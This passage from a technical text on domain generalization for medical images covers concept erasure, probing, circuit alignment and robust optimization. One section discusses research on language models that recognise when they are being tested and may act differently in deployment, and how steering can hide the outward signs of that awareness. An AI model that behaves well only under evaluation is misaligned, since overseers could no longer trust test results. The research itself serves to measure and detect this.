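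LEACE suits differences such as the scanner signal in the blood-cell images, which was mostly a constant offset. But its guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to compute the formula, and it concerns loss, not accuracy. For example, suppose a feature is −1 for two thirds of source films and 2 for the rest, and 1 for two thirds of target films and −2 for the rest. The feature averages 0 in both groups, so logistic regression predicts the same probability for every film. Yet a threshold at 0 correctly identifies the hospital for two thirds of the films.

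Nonlinear probes are harder to block. Suppose a feature equals −1 in half the source films, 1 in the other half, and 0 in every target film. The averages match, but a nonlinear probe can still identify the hospital from the feature's absolute value. Öztürk and colleagues found the same weakness on real faces. LEACE reduced a logistic probe's accuracy on gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a neural network scored 95.8% before removal and 96.0% after. The LEACE paper conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the features, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

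### When removal conflicts with the diagnosis

LEACE equalizes the overall averages, so label shift causes trouble here as well. If the features of sick patients have the same average $m_1$ at both hospitals, and those of healthy patients have the same average $m_0$, then

$$\mathbb E_T[z]-\mathbb E_S[z]=(p_T-p_S)(m_1-m_0)$$

If each class has the same average features in both domains, prevalences of 50% and 80% make the overall averages differ by 0.3 times the gap between the class averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when label rates differ, the domains' averages can match both overall and within each class only if the two class averages are equal ($m_1=m_0$), which leaves no linear signal for the diagnosis in the features.

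They measured the consequences on 19,237 chest radiographs from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Among films with a tube, 88% show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. A tube isn't a domain, but the statistical problem is the same. He and colleagues compared LEACE with a version that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis. The scores are AUCs:

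| Test | Before removal | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best probe for the tube, all films | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Best probe for the tube, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear predictor for pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural network for pneumothorax | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the features still contained information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis gives. Among films with the same diagnosis, probes predicted the tube with an AUC of 0.771, far above the 0.578 that He and colleagues allowed for noise. Testing only on all films together would miss this, because the best probe scored 0.804 there, below the 0.886 achieved by predicting the tube from the true diagnosis alone.

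The within-diagnosis version hid the tube no better than LEACE, but it avoided most of the damage to the linear predictor. This result comes from one pair of attributes at one hospital, and only 170 films show a tube without pneumothorax. Across 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, the benefit appeared mainly where the label and the hidden attribute were strongly associated.

Subtracting each group's average from its features can even add a leak. In the 50% and 80% example, the subtraction shifts the two hospitals' features by different amounts. Sick patients had the same average features at both hospitals before, but now those averages differ by 0.3 times the gap between the classes. On the radiographs, a similar correction raised a neural network's within-diagnosis score for the tube by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original features.

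### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe may identify the domain from features even if the model's predictions don't depend on it. Suppose the representation contains the lung shadow and the machine's mark, and the label predictor gives the mark a weight of zero. A probe could identify the hospital every time, but changing the mark would never change a diagnosis. In the PACS sweep, a probe could still identify the style from the most accurate model's features 89.5% of the time.

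One can test whether a model uses some information by removing it and seeing what changes. *LEACE* reports such an experiment on BERT, which predicts missing words. Removing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time harmed the predictions most at layer 11, although earlier work had found that linear probes read this information best in earlier layers.

This test means little unless the removal is precise. Nullspace projection did the most harm at layer 6, but it deleted 360 dimensions, which probably destroyed other useful information too. A random deletion of the same size is a useful control. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model, using LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random deletion left it at 0.69. A less precise eraser raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated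 how much the model relies on parts of speech.

For a diagnostic model, the equivalent test is to erase the domain from the frozen features, leave the label predictor unchanged and count how many diagnoses change. If more change than after a random deletion, the predictor used something in the erased direction, though that might be age rather than the machine. If few change, the predictor may still use the domain nonlinearly.

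Retraining the predictor would test something different, because a retrained predictor can pick up related clues. When LEACE removed gender from BERT's features for short biographies, the typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the altered features raised the gap to 0.158.

### Whether the model computes its answer in the same way

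A network can treat the two domains differently even when its representation is perfectly invariant. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the features matched perfectly, but the encoder shifted source and target inputs in opposite directions, and every target prediction was wrong.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare the computations directly. For each class and domain, they extract a circuit, the small part of the network that produces predictions of that class. They then score the similarity $S_{ij}$ between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and the circuit for class $j$ in another. With $K$ classes, the circuit alignment score is

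$$\text{CAS}=\frac1K\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}S_{ij}$$

If circuits for the same class have an average similarity of 0.8 across domains, and circuits for different classes 0.3, the score is 0.5. A low score can mean that the network recognizes a class differently in each domain, or that it confuses the classes.

The researchers tested 48 models on PACS, combining four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularization. They trained each model on three visual styles and compared its circuit score on those styles with its accuracy on the fourth. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.88. It was 0.73 when they used accuracy on held-out source images instead of the circuit score, and 0.58 for the best of three common measures of feature similarity. The circuit score's correlation was 0.82 on Office-Home and 0.79 on DomainNet.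 Models trained with DANN or CORAL had higher circuit scores than ordinarily trained models, but lower scores than models trained with invariant risk minimization.

Those are strong correlations, but the researchers assume that circuits are linked to accuracy and check this only on these benchmarks. They prove that a model with perfect accuracy in every domain must have matching circuits, but we can infer little from this about a model that is right 80% of the time. Using different features in different domains can also be the better strategy, as it was in the four-domain example. The source of the accuracies is also unclear. The main text describes training and testing each model, but according to a footnote, the true accuracies come from a public benchmark repository. Another circuit-based method, which had access to unlabelled target images, had a higher correlation on PACS, at 0.98 for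 one architecture.

### A language model that recognizes a test

Language models raise the same questions when the two environments are a test and an ordinary conversation. If a model can tell them apart, its behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies this in six openly available models. The researchers use linear probes to find a direction in a layer's activations that separates the two contexts. They can then push the model towards or away from "this is a test" by adding a multiple of that direction while it writes:

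$$a\ \leftarrow\ a+\alpha c$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $c$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scores how strongly the output text alone suggests that the first model knows it is being tested.

A lower score from this judge would mean that the model's writing shows less awareness of being tested, but the model could still recognize the test and act on it. Adding the same vector in both contexts also doesn't hide the difference between them at that layer. Every activation moves by the same amount, so tests and conversations remain exactly as far apart, and a newly trained probe would separate them just as well. The vector may still change activations in later layers and the model's behaviour. Detecting this requires training new probes on those layers and comparing the model's answers with those it gives when a random vector of the same size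 is added.

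## Training on perturbed examples when the target is unknown

Hiding the domain and probing for it afterwards both require films from at least two hospitals. A manufacturer with films from only one hospital can instead train the model on altered versions of those films. An adversary makes these versions as hard for the model as it can within a limit on how much they may change, and that limit determines which new hospitals the training prepares the model for.

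### A ball around the training data

Let $P_0$ be the source distribution and $\theta$ all the weights of the model. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, minimize the worst average loss over every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the source:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

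Here $W_c$ is the Wasserstein distance, as in the Wasserstein critic, but with a general cost $c$ for moving probability in place of plain distance:

$$W_c(P,P_0)=\inf_{M}\ \mathbb E_{M}\big[c\big((x',y'),(x,y)\big)\big]$$

A plan $M$ sets how much probability moves from each source example $(x,y)$ to each new example $(x',y')$, and $c$ is the cost of moving one unit of probability. A common choice for $c$ is half the squared distance, $\tfrac12\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$.

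Suppose films differ only in brightness. Half the source films have brightness 0.2 and half 0.4, while half the films from a new hospital have brightness 0.3 and half 0.5. Raising the brightness of every source film by 0.1 produces the new hospital's distribution, at a transport cost of $\tfrac12\times0.1^2=0.005$ per film. Moving the films at 0.2 to 0.5 and those at 0.4 to 0.3 produces the same distribution, but the average transport cost is 0.025. The distance between the two distributions is the lowest average transport cost of any plan, which is 0.005 here.

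The new hospital lies inside any ball with a radius of 0.005 or more, even though no source film has a brightness of 0.3 or 0.5. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares how probable each film is under two distributions, is infinite here because the new hospital's films have zero probability at the source. A ball based on that divergence contains only reweightings of the source films, which can be enough for reweighting known groups of patients but can't represent a new kind of film.

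The radius limits the average cost, so the adversary can concentrate its changes on a few films. With $\rho=0.005$, it can move every film by 0.1, or move 1% of the films by 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

Sinha and colleagues set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so the adversary can't raise the loss by relabelling sick patients as healthy. This also means that every distribution in the ball has the same proportion of sick patients as the source. A hospital with the same kinds of film but a different prevalence is infinitely far from the source, so the method offers no protection against label shift.

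An infinite penalty can also confine the adversary to part of the image. If the penalty is zero in the corner where technicians place the metal token and infinite elsewhere, for example, the model learns to handle only changes to the token.

### Replacing the radius with a price

For a deep network, nobody can search the whole ball for the worst distribution. Sinha and colleagues therefore drop the fixed radius and charge the adversary a price $\gamma$ for movement:

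$$\sup_P\Big\{\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;x,y)]-\gamma W_c(P,P_0)\Big\}$$

The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, so choosing a distribution and paying for it amounts to choosing a plan directly. A plan can send each source example anywhere, and where one example goes doesn't restrict the others. The best plan therefore sends each example to the point where its own loss minus its own price is highest. With half the squared distance as the cost, the expression equals

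$$\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)\big],\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)=\sup_{x'}\Big\{\ell(\theta;x',y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert x'-x\rVert^2\Big\}$$

The search over distributions has become a separate search for each film.

Suppose the loss rises with a constant slope of 2 as a feature increases. Moving the feature by $\delta$ raises the loss by $2\delta$ and costs $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\delta^2$. The difference is largest when the next small movement gains exactly what it costs, which gives $2=\gamma\delta$, or $\delta=2/\gamma$:

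| Price $\gamma$ | Movement | Rise in loss | Price paid | Rise minus price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A lower penalty weight produces larger changes, and so a larger radius. If the loss has a slope of 2 at every example, a weight of 4 changes each example by 0.5, which gives $\rho=\tfrac12\times0.5^2=0.125$. A weight of 1 changes each example by 2, which gives $\rho=2$.

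Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a film $x$ with its label and start with $x'=x$.
2. Take several gradient steps on $x'$ to increase the loss minus the price. Sinha and colleagues take 15.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x'$ with respect to the model's weights, and update the weights to reduce the loss.

The third step can treat $x'$ as fixed because small changes to $x'$ near the best point hardly change the loss minus the penalty. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

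The effect resembles a penalty on the model's sensitivity. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020) prove in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations* that, for small radii, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus the radius, measured as a distance, times the typical size of the loss gradient. In the example with a price of 4, a distance of 0.5 times a slope of 2 gives the rise of 1. Training on altered films therefore favours models whose loss changes little when the films change slightly.

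### Why the price must exceed the curvature

Most losses are curved. Suppose the loss has a slope of 2 at the original film and a curvature (second derivative) of 3. Moving by $\delta$ now raises the loss by $2\delta+1.5\delta^2$, so the adversary maximizes

$$2\delta-\frac{\gamma-3}{2}\delta^2$$

At $\gamma=4$ the best movement is 2, four times as far as without curvature, and at $\gamma=3.5$ it is 4. At $\gamma=3$ or below there is no best movement, because the loss grows faster than the penalty for moving, and the search runs to the edge of the allowed inputs.

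If the loss has curvature at most $L$ in every direction, a perturbation penalty with weight above $L$ ensures that the loss minus the penalty has a single peak. Gradient steps then approach that peak quickly. With a smaller weight, there may be many peaks, and the search can stop at one that isn't the highest.

When the price is high enough, Sinha and colleagues prove that training converges to a point where the gradient of the penalized objective is zero, at the usual rate for non-convex problems. They also give a certificate. With high probability over the $n$ training examples, the following holds for every radius $\rho$:

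$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon_n$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks with more data. Take the example with constant slope and $\gamma=4$, and suppose the average loss on unaltered films is 0.3. The average of $\phi_\gamma$ is then 0.8. Leaving out the sampling error, the certificate for $\rho=0.125$ is $4\times0.125+0.8=1.3$, exactly the loss on the altered films. For $\rho=0.5$ it is 2.8, while the true worst loss is 2.3. The certificate is valid at both radii but exact only at the one that corresponds to the price.

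The certificate is useful only if the search finds the maximum. Otherwise, the computed $\phi_\gamma$ is too small and the true worst loss may exceed the supposed bound. Most networks with ReLU units cannot have exact certificates, because a ReLU's slope jumps at zero and no finite penalty exceeds the resulting curvature. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst alteration for such networks is NP-hard, and use a smoother unit, the ELU, instead. They also acknowledge that the sampling error may be too large for security-critical applications.

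In their MNIST experiment, the penalty for perturbing an image was high enough for the method's guarantees to hold on 98% of the training images. Their model and the four they compared it with all had at least 99% test accuracy, and theirs resisted attacks better than networks from three other kinds of adversarial training. However, they designed the method for imperceptible changes. With a low penalty, which allows large changes, it loses its guarantees and did worse than the alternatives. Images from different hospitals usually differ visibly, so domain generalization often needs a penalty too low for the guarantees to hold.

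The penalized objective is still in use. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) states it with a Wasserstein-1 distance and repeats the claim that a large enough penalty makes the search easy. But Wasserstein-1 normally uses plain distance, and the argument depends on squared distance. If the loss has a constant slope of 2 and the penalty is $\gamma\lvert\delta\rvert$, a film doesn't move at all when $\gamma$ is above 2 and moves without limit when it is below 2. A plain-distance penalty also doesn't offset the curvature of the loss.

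### Measuring distance between features

Distance between pixels is a poor measure of whether two films mean the same thing. Inverting the colour scale, as Mount Sinai's emergency department did, changes nearly every pixel but not the diagnosis, while erasing a faint shadow changes few pixels and may remove the disease. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, therefore measure distance between the outputs $g(x)$ of the network's last hidden layer:

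$$c_\theta\big((x',y'),(x,y)\big)=\tfrac12\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y'\ne y\}$$

The last term again makes it infinitely expensive to change the label. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Train the network on the source examples for a short time. For digits this took 100 updates.
2. Draw as many examples from the current training set as the source originally contained. Alter each one with gradient steps that increase the loss minus $\gamma$ times the feature distance. For digits they took 15 steps.
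3. Add the altered examples to the training set under their original labels, and keep everything already there.
4. Repeat these steps for $K$ rounds. Later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds altered, so some examples move further and further from the source.
5. Train the network on the whole enlarged set.
6. Run the procedure for several values of $\gamma$ and keep every model. For each new image, use the prediction of the most confident model.

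With 10,000 original images, two rounds of perturbation increase the training set to 30,000. Volpi and colleagues kept seven models, with penalty weights from 1 down to one millionth. Choosing among them by confidence is a heuristic, because a model can be confident and wrong on an unfamiliar image.

Measuring distance between features limits which perturbations are useful to the adversary. The loss depends on an image only through $g(x)$, so a colour change that leaves the features unchanged adds no distance but can't raise the loss either. The adversary has to change the features to raise the loss, though it can make large pixel changes to do so. The features also come from the model being trained, so if that model relies on the metal token, changing the token counts as changing the image's meaning.

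Volpi and colleagues also derive an approximation for high prices:

$$\phi_\gamma\approx\ell+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\nabla_z\ell\rVert^2$$

where $z=g(x)$. (Their main text prints $1/\gamma$, but their proof gives $1/(2\gamma)$, which also matches the slope example: $4/8=0.5$.) For a classifier, this gradient is the difference between the average of the final layer's weights for all classes, weighted by predicted probability, and its weights for the correct class. The penalty therefore falls as the model becomes confident in the correct answer, whereas standard weight penalties pull all weights towards zero.

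### Results on digits and street scenes

For the digit experiment, Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST images and tested on house numbers (SVHN), digits over colour photographs (MNIST-M), computer-made digits (SYN) and scanned postal digits (USPS). With $\gamma=1$, the average accuracies in percent were:

| Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 28.3 | 54.8 | 40.6 | 78.9 |
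| One round | 28.4 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 77.8 |
| Two rounds | 30.6 | 57.9 | 43.1 | 77.2 |
| Four rounds | 33.5 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 76.8 |

Four rounds of training on perturbed examples raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.2 points on the three collections that look least like MNIST, though the model still misclassified two thirds of the house numbers. On USPS, which closely resembles MNIST, accuracy fell by 2.1 points. Volpi and colleagues attribute this drop to training that favors distant domains over near ones.

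The size of the penalty for moving an image made surprisingly little difference. Across eleven values from one millionth to 10,000, accuracy on SVHN after four rounds stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%, with no clear trend. This is convenient when there is no target to tune on, but in theory the penalty should control how far images move. A likely explanation at the low end is that 15 gradient steps can move an image only so far, even with almost no penalty, so the number and size of the steps set the limit instead.

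Unlabelled target images can help much more, as they did in domain-adversarial training on MNIST-M. In Volpi and colleagues' comparison, ADDA, which adapts to target images, did slightly better than their method on MNIST-M and clearly better on USPS, but worse on the computer-made digits, despite using many target images.

The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-generated street scenes, and the task was to label every pixel as road, car and so on. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes, with 100 for a perfect match. Each model trained on 900 images from one location in one condition. These are averages over two other locations in five conditions each, after one round with $\gamma=1$:

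| Training images | Ordinary training | With altered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highway, dawn | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| Highway, fog | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Highway, night | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| Highway, spring | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Highway, winter | 15.9 | 19.4 |
| New York-like city, night | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| New York-like city, spring | 20.2 | 17.9 |

The largest gain came from training on the highway at night. Volpi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on night scenes makes a model depend on darkness, and that the altered images help correct this. But the model trained on the New York-like city in spring did worse with the altered images in nine of its ten tests, and the method gives practitioners no way to predict this.

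### Whether the perturbations resemble a new environment

A gradient shows which pixel changes would most mislead the current model, but a new scanner need not produce those changes. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) argues that adversarial examples often introduce only localized perturbations, whereas a different machine may change the contrast, noise and sharpness of the whole image.

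The available comparisons support this objection. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Adaptive Normalization for Single Domain Generalization*, list results for several methods on the same digit collections, again with MNIST as the only source:

| Method | MNIST-M | USPS | Average of all four targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 52.7 | 76.9 | 49.3 |
| Volpi and colleagues' method | 60.4 | 77.3 | 54.6 |
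| With meta-learning (M-ADA) | 67.9 | 78.5 | 59.5 |
| With maximum entropy (ME-ADA) | 63.3 | 81.0 | 59.3 |
| Random search over image transformations | 81.5 | 83.1 | 68.5 |

M-ADA adds an autoencoder to push altered images further from the source. It then uses meta-learning to train the model so that an update on the source images also helps on the altered ones. ME-ADA adds the entropy of the model's predictions to the adversary's objective, so the adversary favours images for which those predictions are uncertain. Each method raises the average by about five points over the original method.

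Volpi and Murino's random search improves the average by another nine points without using image gradients. It tries combinations of ordinary image transformations and trains on the combination that lowers accuracy most. The search can use only transformations from a preset list, and these affect the whole image. Its success may depend on how well the list suits these digits, but the result shows that the kind of change allowed can matter more than how precisely the adversary optimizes it.

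The network's design can also matter more than the adversary. Fan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Average accuracy was 73.8% with ordinary training and 75.7% with Volpi and colleagues' method. Fan and colleagues then changed the normalization layer so that the network learns to rescale its features for each image instead of relying on averages from training. This reached 82.0% without any altered images, and combining it with Volpi and colleagues' method gave 86.0%. The adversary therefore helped, but the weak normalization layer had caused more of the original failure.

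With labelled films from several hospitals, the adversary can target differences between environments directly, as CrossGrad does. This method, which Shankar and colleagues proposed in 2018 as cross-gradient training, trains a label predictor and a domain classifier side by side and alters each film in two ways:

$$x_{\text{dom}}=x+\epsilon\,\nabla_x\ell_{\text{domain}},\qquad x_{\text{lab}}=x+\epsilon\,\nabla_x\ell_{\text{label}}$$

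The label predictor also trains on $x_{\text{dom}}$, which looks less typical of its own hospital but keeps its diagnosis. The domain classifier also trains on $x_{\text{lab}}$, whose diagnosis is harder to recognize, which discourages the classifier from using the diagnosis to guess the hospital. Pneumonia is much rarer at NIH than at Mount Sinai, so if the classifier did rely on the diagnosis, perturbing a film along the gradient of the domain loss might add or remove signs of pneumonia and make the film's label wrong.

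Another approach is to learn what changes between domains look like. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trains a network $G(x,\delta)$ that redraws an image $x$ with an appearance set by a code $\delta$. The adversary then searches over codes instead of pixels:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(\theta;G(x,\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Robey learned such models from the training domains of three datasets: tissue slides from several hospitals, satellite images, and PACS, which has images in four visual styles. He also tested whether a model of variation learned on one dataset could be reused on another. If so, a manufacturer with films from only one hospital could use a model of scanner differences learned from public data.

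A learned model produces only the kinds of variation in its training data, and it can also change the diagnosis. A model that learns to turn NIH films into Mount Sinai films, for example, may add shadows as well as change the contrast. A radiologist should inspect a sample of the redrawn films before anyone trains on them.

### How large to make the ball

If the radius is too small, the ball doesn't include data from any other real hospital, and the model learns to resist only changes too small to notice. If the radius is too large, the ball includes films that no longer match their labels.

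Suppose one feature measures the lung shadow, with healthy patients' films at 0 and sick patients' films at 1. If the adversary can move each film by up to 0.4, healthy films stay at or below 0.4 and sick films at or above 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. If it can move each film by up to 0.6, a healthy film can appear at 0.6 and a sick one at 0.4, so no threshold can separate them perfectly. The model then does best by becoming less certain of every diagnosis, even for unaltered films.

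When there are several sources, the differences among them can be used to set the radius. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge*, average each class's distribution across the sources and make the radius just large enough to reach the most distant source. On VLCS, which has photographs of five categories, the balls of this radius around the class averages overlapped for all ten pairs of classes, so the adversary could have given any two classes the same distribution. To prevent this, they require the worst-case distributions for different classes to stay a minimum distance apart, and suggest tuning that minimum on a validation domain.

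Feature distances have no natural scale, so a radius of 1 can be small for one network and large for another. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, use the model's errors to set the scale. For each source image, they find the nearest point in feature space that the model would misclassify. They define one unit as the distance from the source distribution to the distribution of these points. A ball of radius one unit around the source distribution therefore contains a distribution on which the current model is always wrong.

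They also keep the radius fixed by adjusting the penalty $\gamma$ during training. The penalty rises when the altered examples move further than the radius allows and falls when they move less. A practitioner can then choose a radius in meaningful units instead of guessing a value for $\gamma$.

### The cost in accuracy

Kwon and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse the robust model can be on ordinary data, and this limit grows with the radius. They also argue that gaining robustness necessarily reduces accuracy, but an upper limit alone doesn't show that any accuracy is lost. A model that ignores the metal token, for example, could become both more robust and more accurate. Still, the robust model minimizes a different loss from the ordinary model, so it will probably lose some accuracy whenever the same features are both fragile and useful.

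Adversarial training can substantially reduce accuracy on corrupted images. Fan and colleagues tested the standard form, which uses projected gradient descent to alter each training image in several steps while keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 61.6%, compared with 73.8% for ordinary training. At the mildest level of corruption, where the images are closest to ordinary photographs, it scored 73.1%, compared with 87.8%, and at the most severe level it was still 7 points behind. Robustness to tiny worst-case changes therefore did not carry over to visible ones such as blur and noise.

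Robey trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing emphasis on robustness. In both, accuracy on unaltered images fell as accuracy under attack rose. The drop on USPS in Volpi and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence. All 44 of their combinations of penalty and number of rounds scored 0.1 to 3.1 points below ordinary training, but Fan and colleagues list a gain of 0.4 points for the same method.

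Mehra and colleagues measured the cost at several radii. They trained on handwritten digits at rotations of 0 and 15 degrees and tested on larger rotations. All the models also aligned the two sources with each other. The certified loss is the worst loss of any distribution as far from the sources as the test domain:

| Radius in training | Accuracy at 30° (%) | Certified loss at 30° | Accuracy at 45° (%) | Certified loss at 45° |
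| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 92.1 | 1.87 | 65.6 | 3.76 |
| 0.5 units | 89.6 | 0.85 | 61.1 | 2.02 |
| 1 unit | 88.3 | 0.80 | 54.3 | 1.78 |
| 1.5 units | 86.9 | 0.87 | 54.5 | 1.77 |

Training with the adversary cut the certified loss by about half, but accuracy on the actual new domains fell by up to 5 points at 30 degrees and up to 11 points at 45 degrees. On PACS, with cartoons and sketches as source domains, accuracy on photographs fell from 91.6% to between 85.9% and 89.4%. Accuracy on paintings fell at the two smaller radii and rose by one point at the largest.

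The lower certified loss means the models are better protected against the worst distribution at a given distance from the sources. Mehra and colleagues take it as a sign that the models generalize better, but a real domain may be nowhere near that worst case. In their tests, one model's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% on domains at the same distance from the sources. For a manufacturer that cares about the hospitals it will serve, a lower certified loss is a poor reason to accept lower accuracy.

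These detailed measurements date from 2021 and 2022 and come from small benchmarks, so the size of the drawback may differ for current large pretrained encoders. A practitioner can measure it by starting with no adversary and raising the perturbation radius in steps. The model needs testing at each step on both ordinary held-out films and films from a source that differs from the rest. A single hospital may have such a source. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines, so a model trained only on films from the wards could be tested on emergency films before it is used at a new hospital.

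## Training for the worst of several environments

A model trained on films from the wards and the emergency department can still fail in the emergency department, because ordinary training minimizes the average loss. If that department supplies 5% of the films and the model gets 40% of them wrong, halving that error rate lowers the overall error rate by only one percentage point. An adversary can correct this imbalance by changing how much each department or hospital counts during training, without altering any film.

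### Reweighting known groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a practical algorithm for this approach, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Every training example needs a group label. A group can be a hospital, or a combination such as "pneumonia at NIH". With $P_g$ for the distribution of group $g$ and $q$ for a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1, the objective is

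$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_g q_g\,\mathbb E_{P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]\ =\ \min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb E_{P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average of group losses can't exceed the largest one. A model with a low loss on its worst group therefore has a low loss on every mixture of the groups. If each group is a combination of hospital and diagnosis, those mixtures include every change in prevalence, which the method of Sinha and colleagues can't cover. The mixtures don't include films from a new kind of machine.

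Training repeats three steps:

1. Measure the loss $\ell_g$ on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell_g}$, where $\eta$ is a fixed rate, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g\ell_g$.

With three hospitals, equal starting weights and $\eta=1$, one step looks like this:

| Hospital | Loss | $e^{\text{loss}}$ | New weight |
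| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.49 |

If the losses never changed, hospital C would have more than 99% of the weight after ten steps. In practice, training on C's films lowers its loss, and once that loss falls below the others, C's weight shrinks. When training settles, the hospitals that still have weight have equal losses. A smaller rate changes the weights more slowly, so at $\eta=0.1$ the same step gives weights of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35.

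The published algorithm processes one group at a time and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. An earlier algorithm trained only on whichever group currently had the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

### Why an overfitted network gains little

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on data where a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. Their Waterbirds collection places photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. Waterbirds usually appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. The groups combine the label with the clue, so each collection has four. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. These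 are test accuracies in percent:

| Collection and training | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard settings | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
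| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard settings, both methods correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. A large network can do this by memorizing the rare images, even if it uses the background for all the others. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so no group stands out as the worst for the adversary to select, and the gradient is almost zero. The failure appears only on new images of the rare group, which the training loss doesn't measure.

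Group DRO still gained 17 points on Waterbirds with standard settings, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly there. The weights may have affected what the network learned before the losses vanished.

Strong regularization keeps the network from memorizing every training image, so it has to get some wrong. The penalty on large weights was 10,000 times the usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. With this penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the rare group's *training* images correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. Regularization without the adversary therefore made the worst group's accuracy much lower.

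The model still overfits small groups more than large ones. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group, before choosing the group with the highest loss. With $C=2$, their best setting on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

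### Why the adversary must reweight whole groups

Letting the adversary reweight individual films instead of groups avoids the work of collecting group labels, but it can produce the same classifier as ordinary training, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*.

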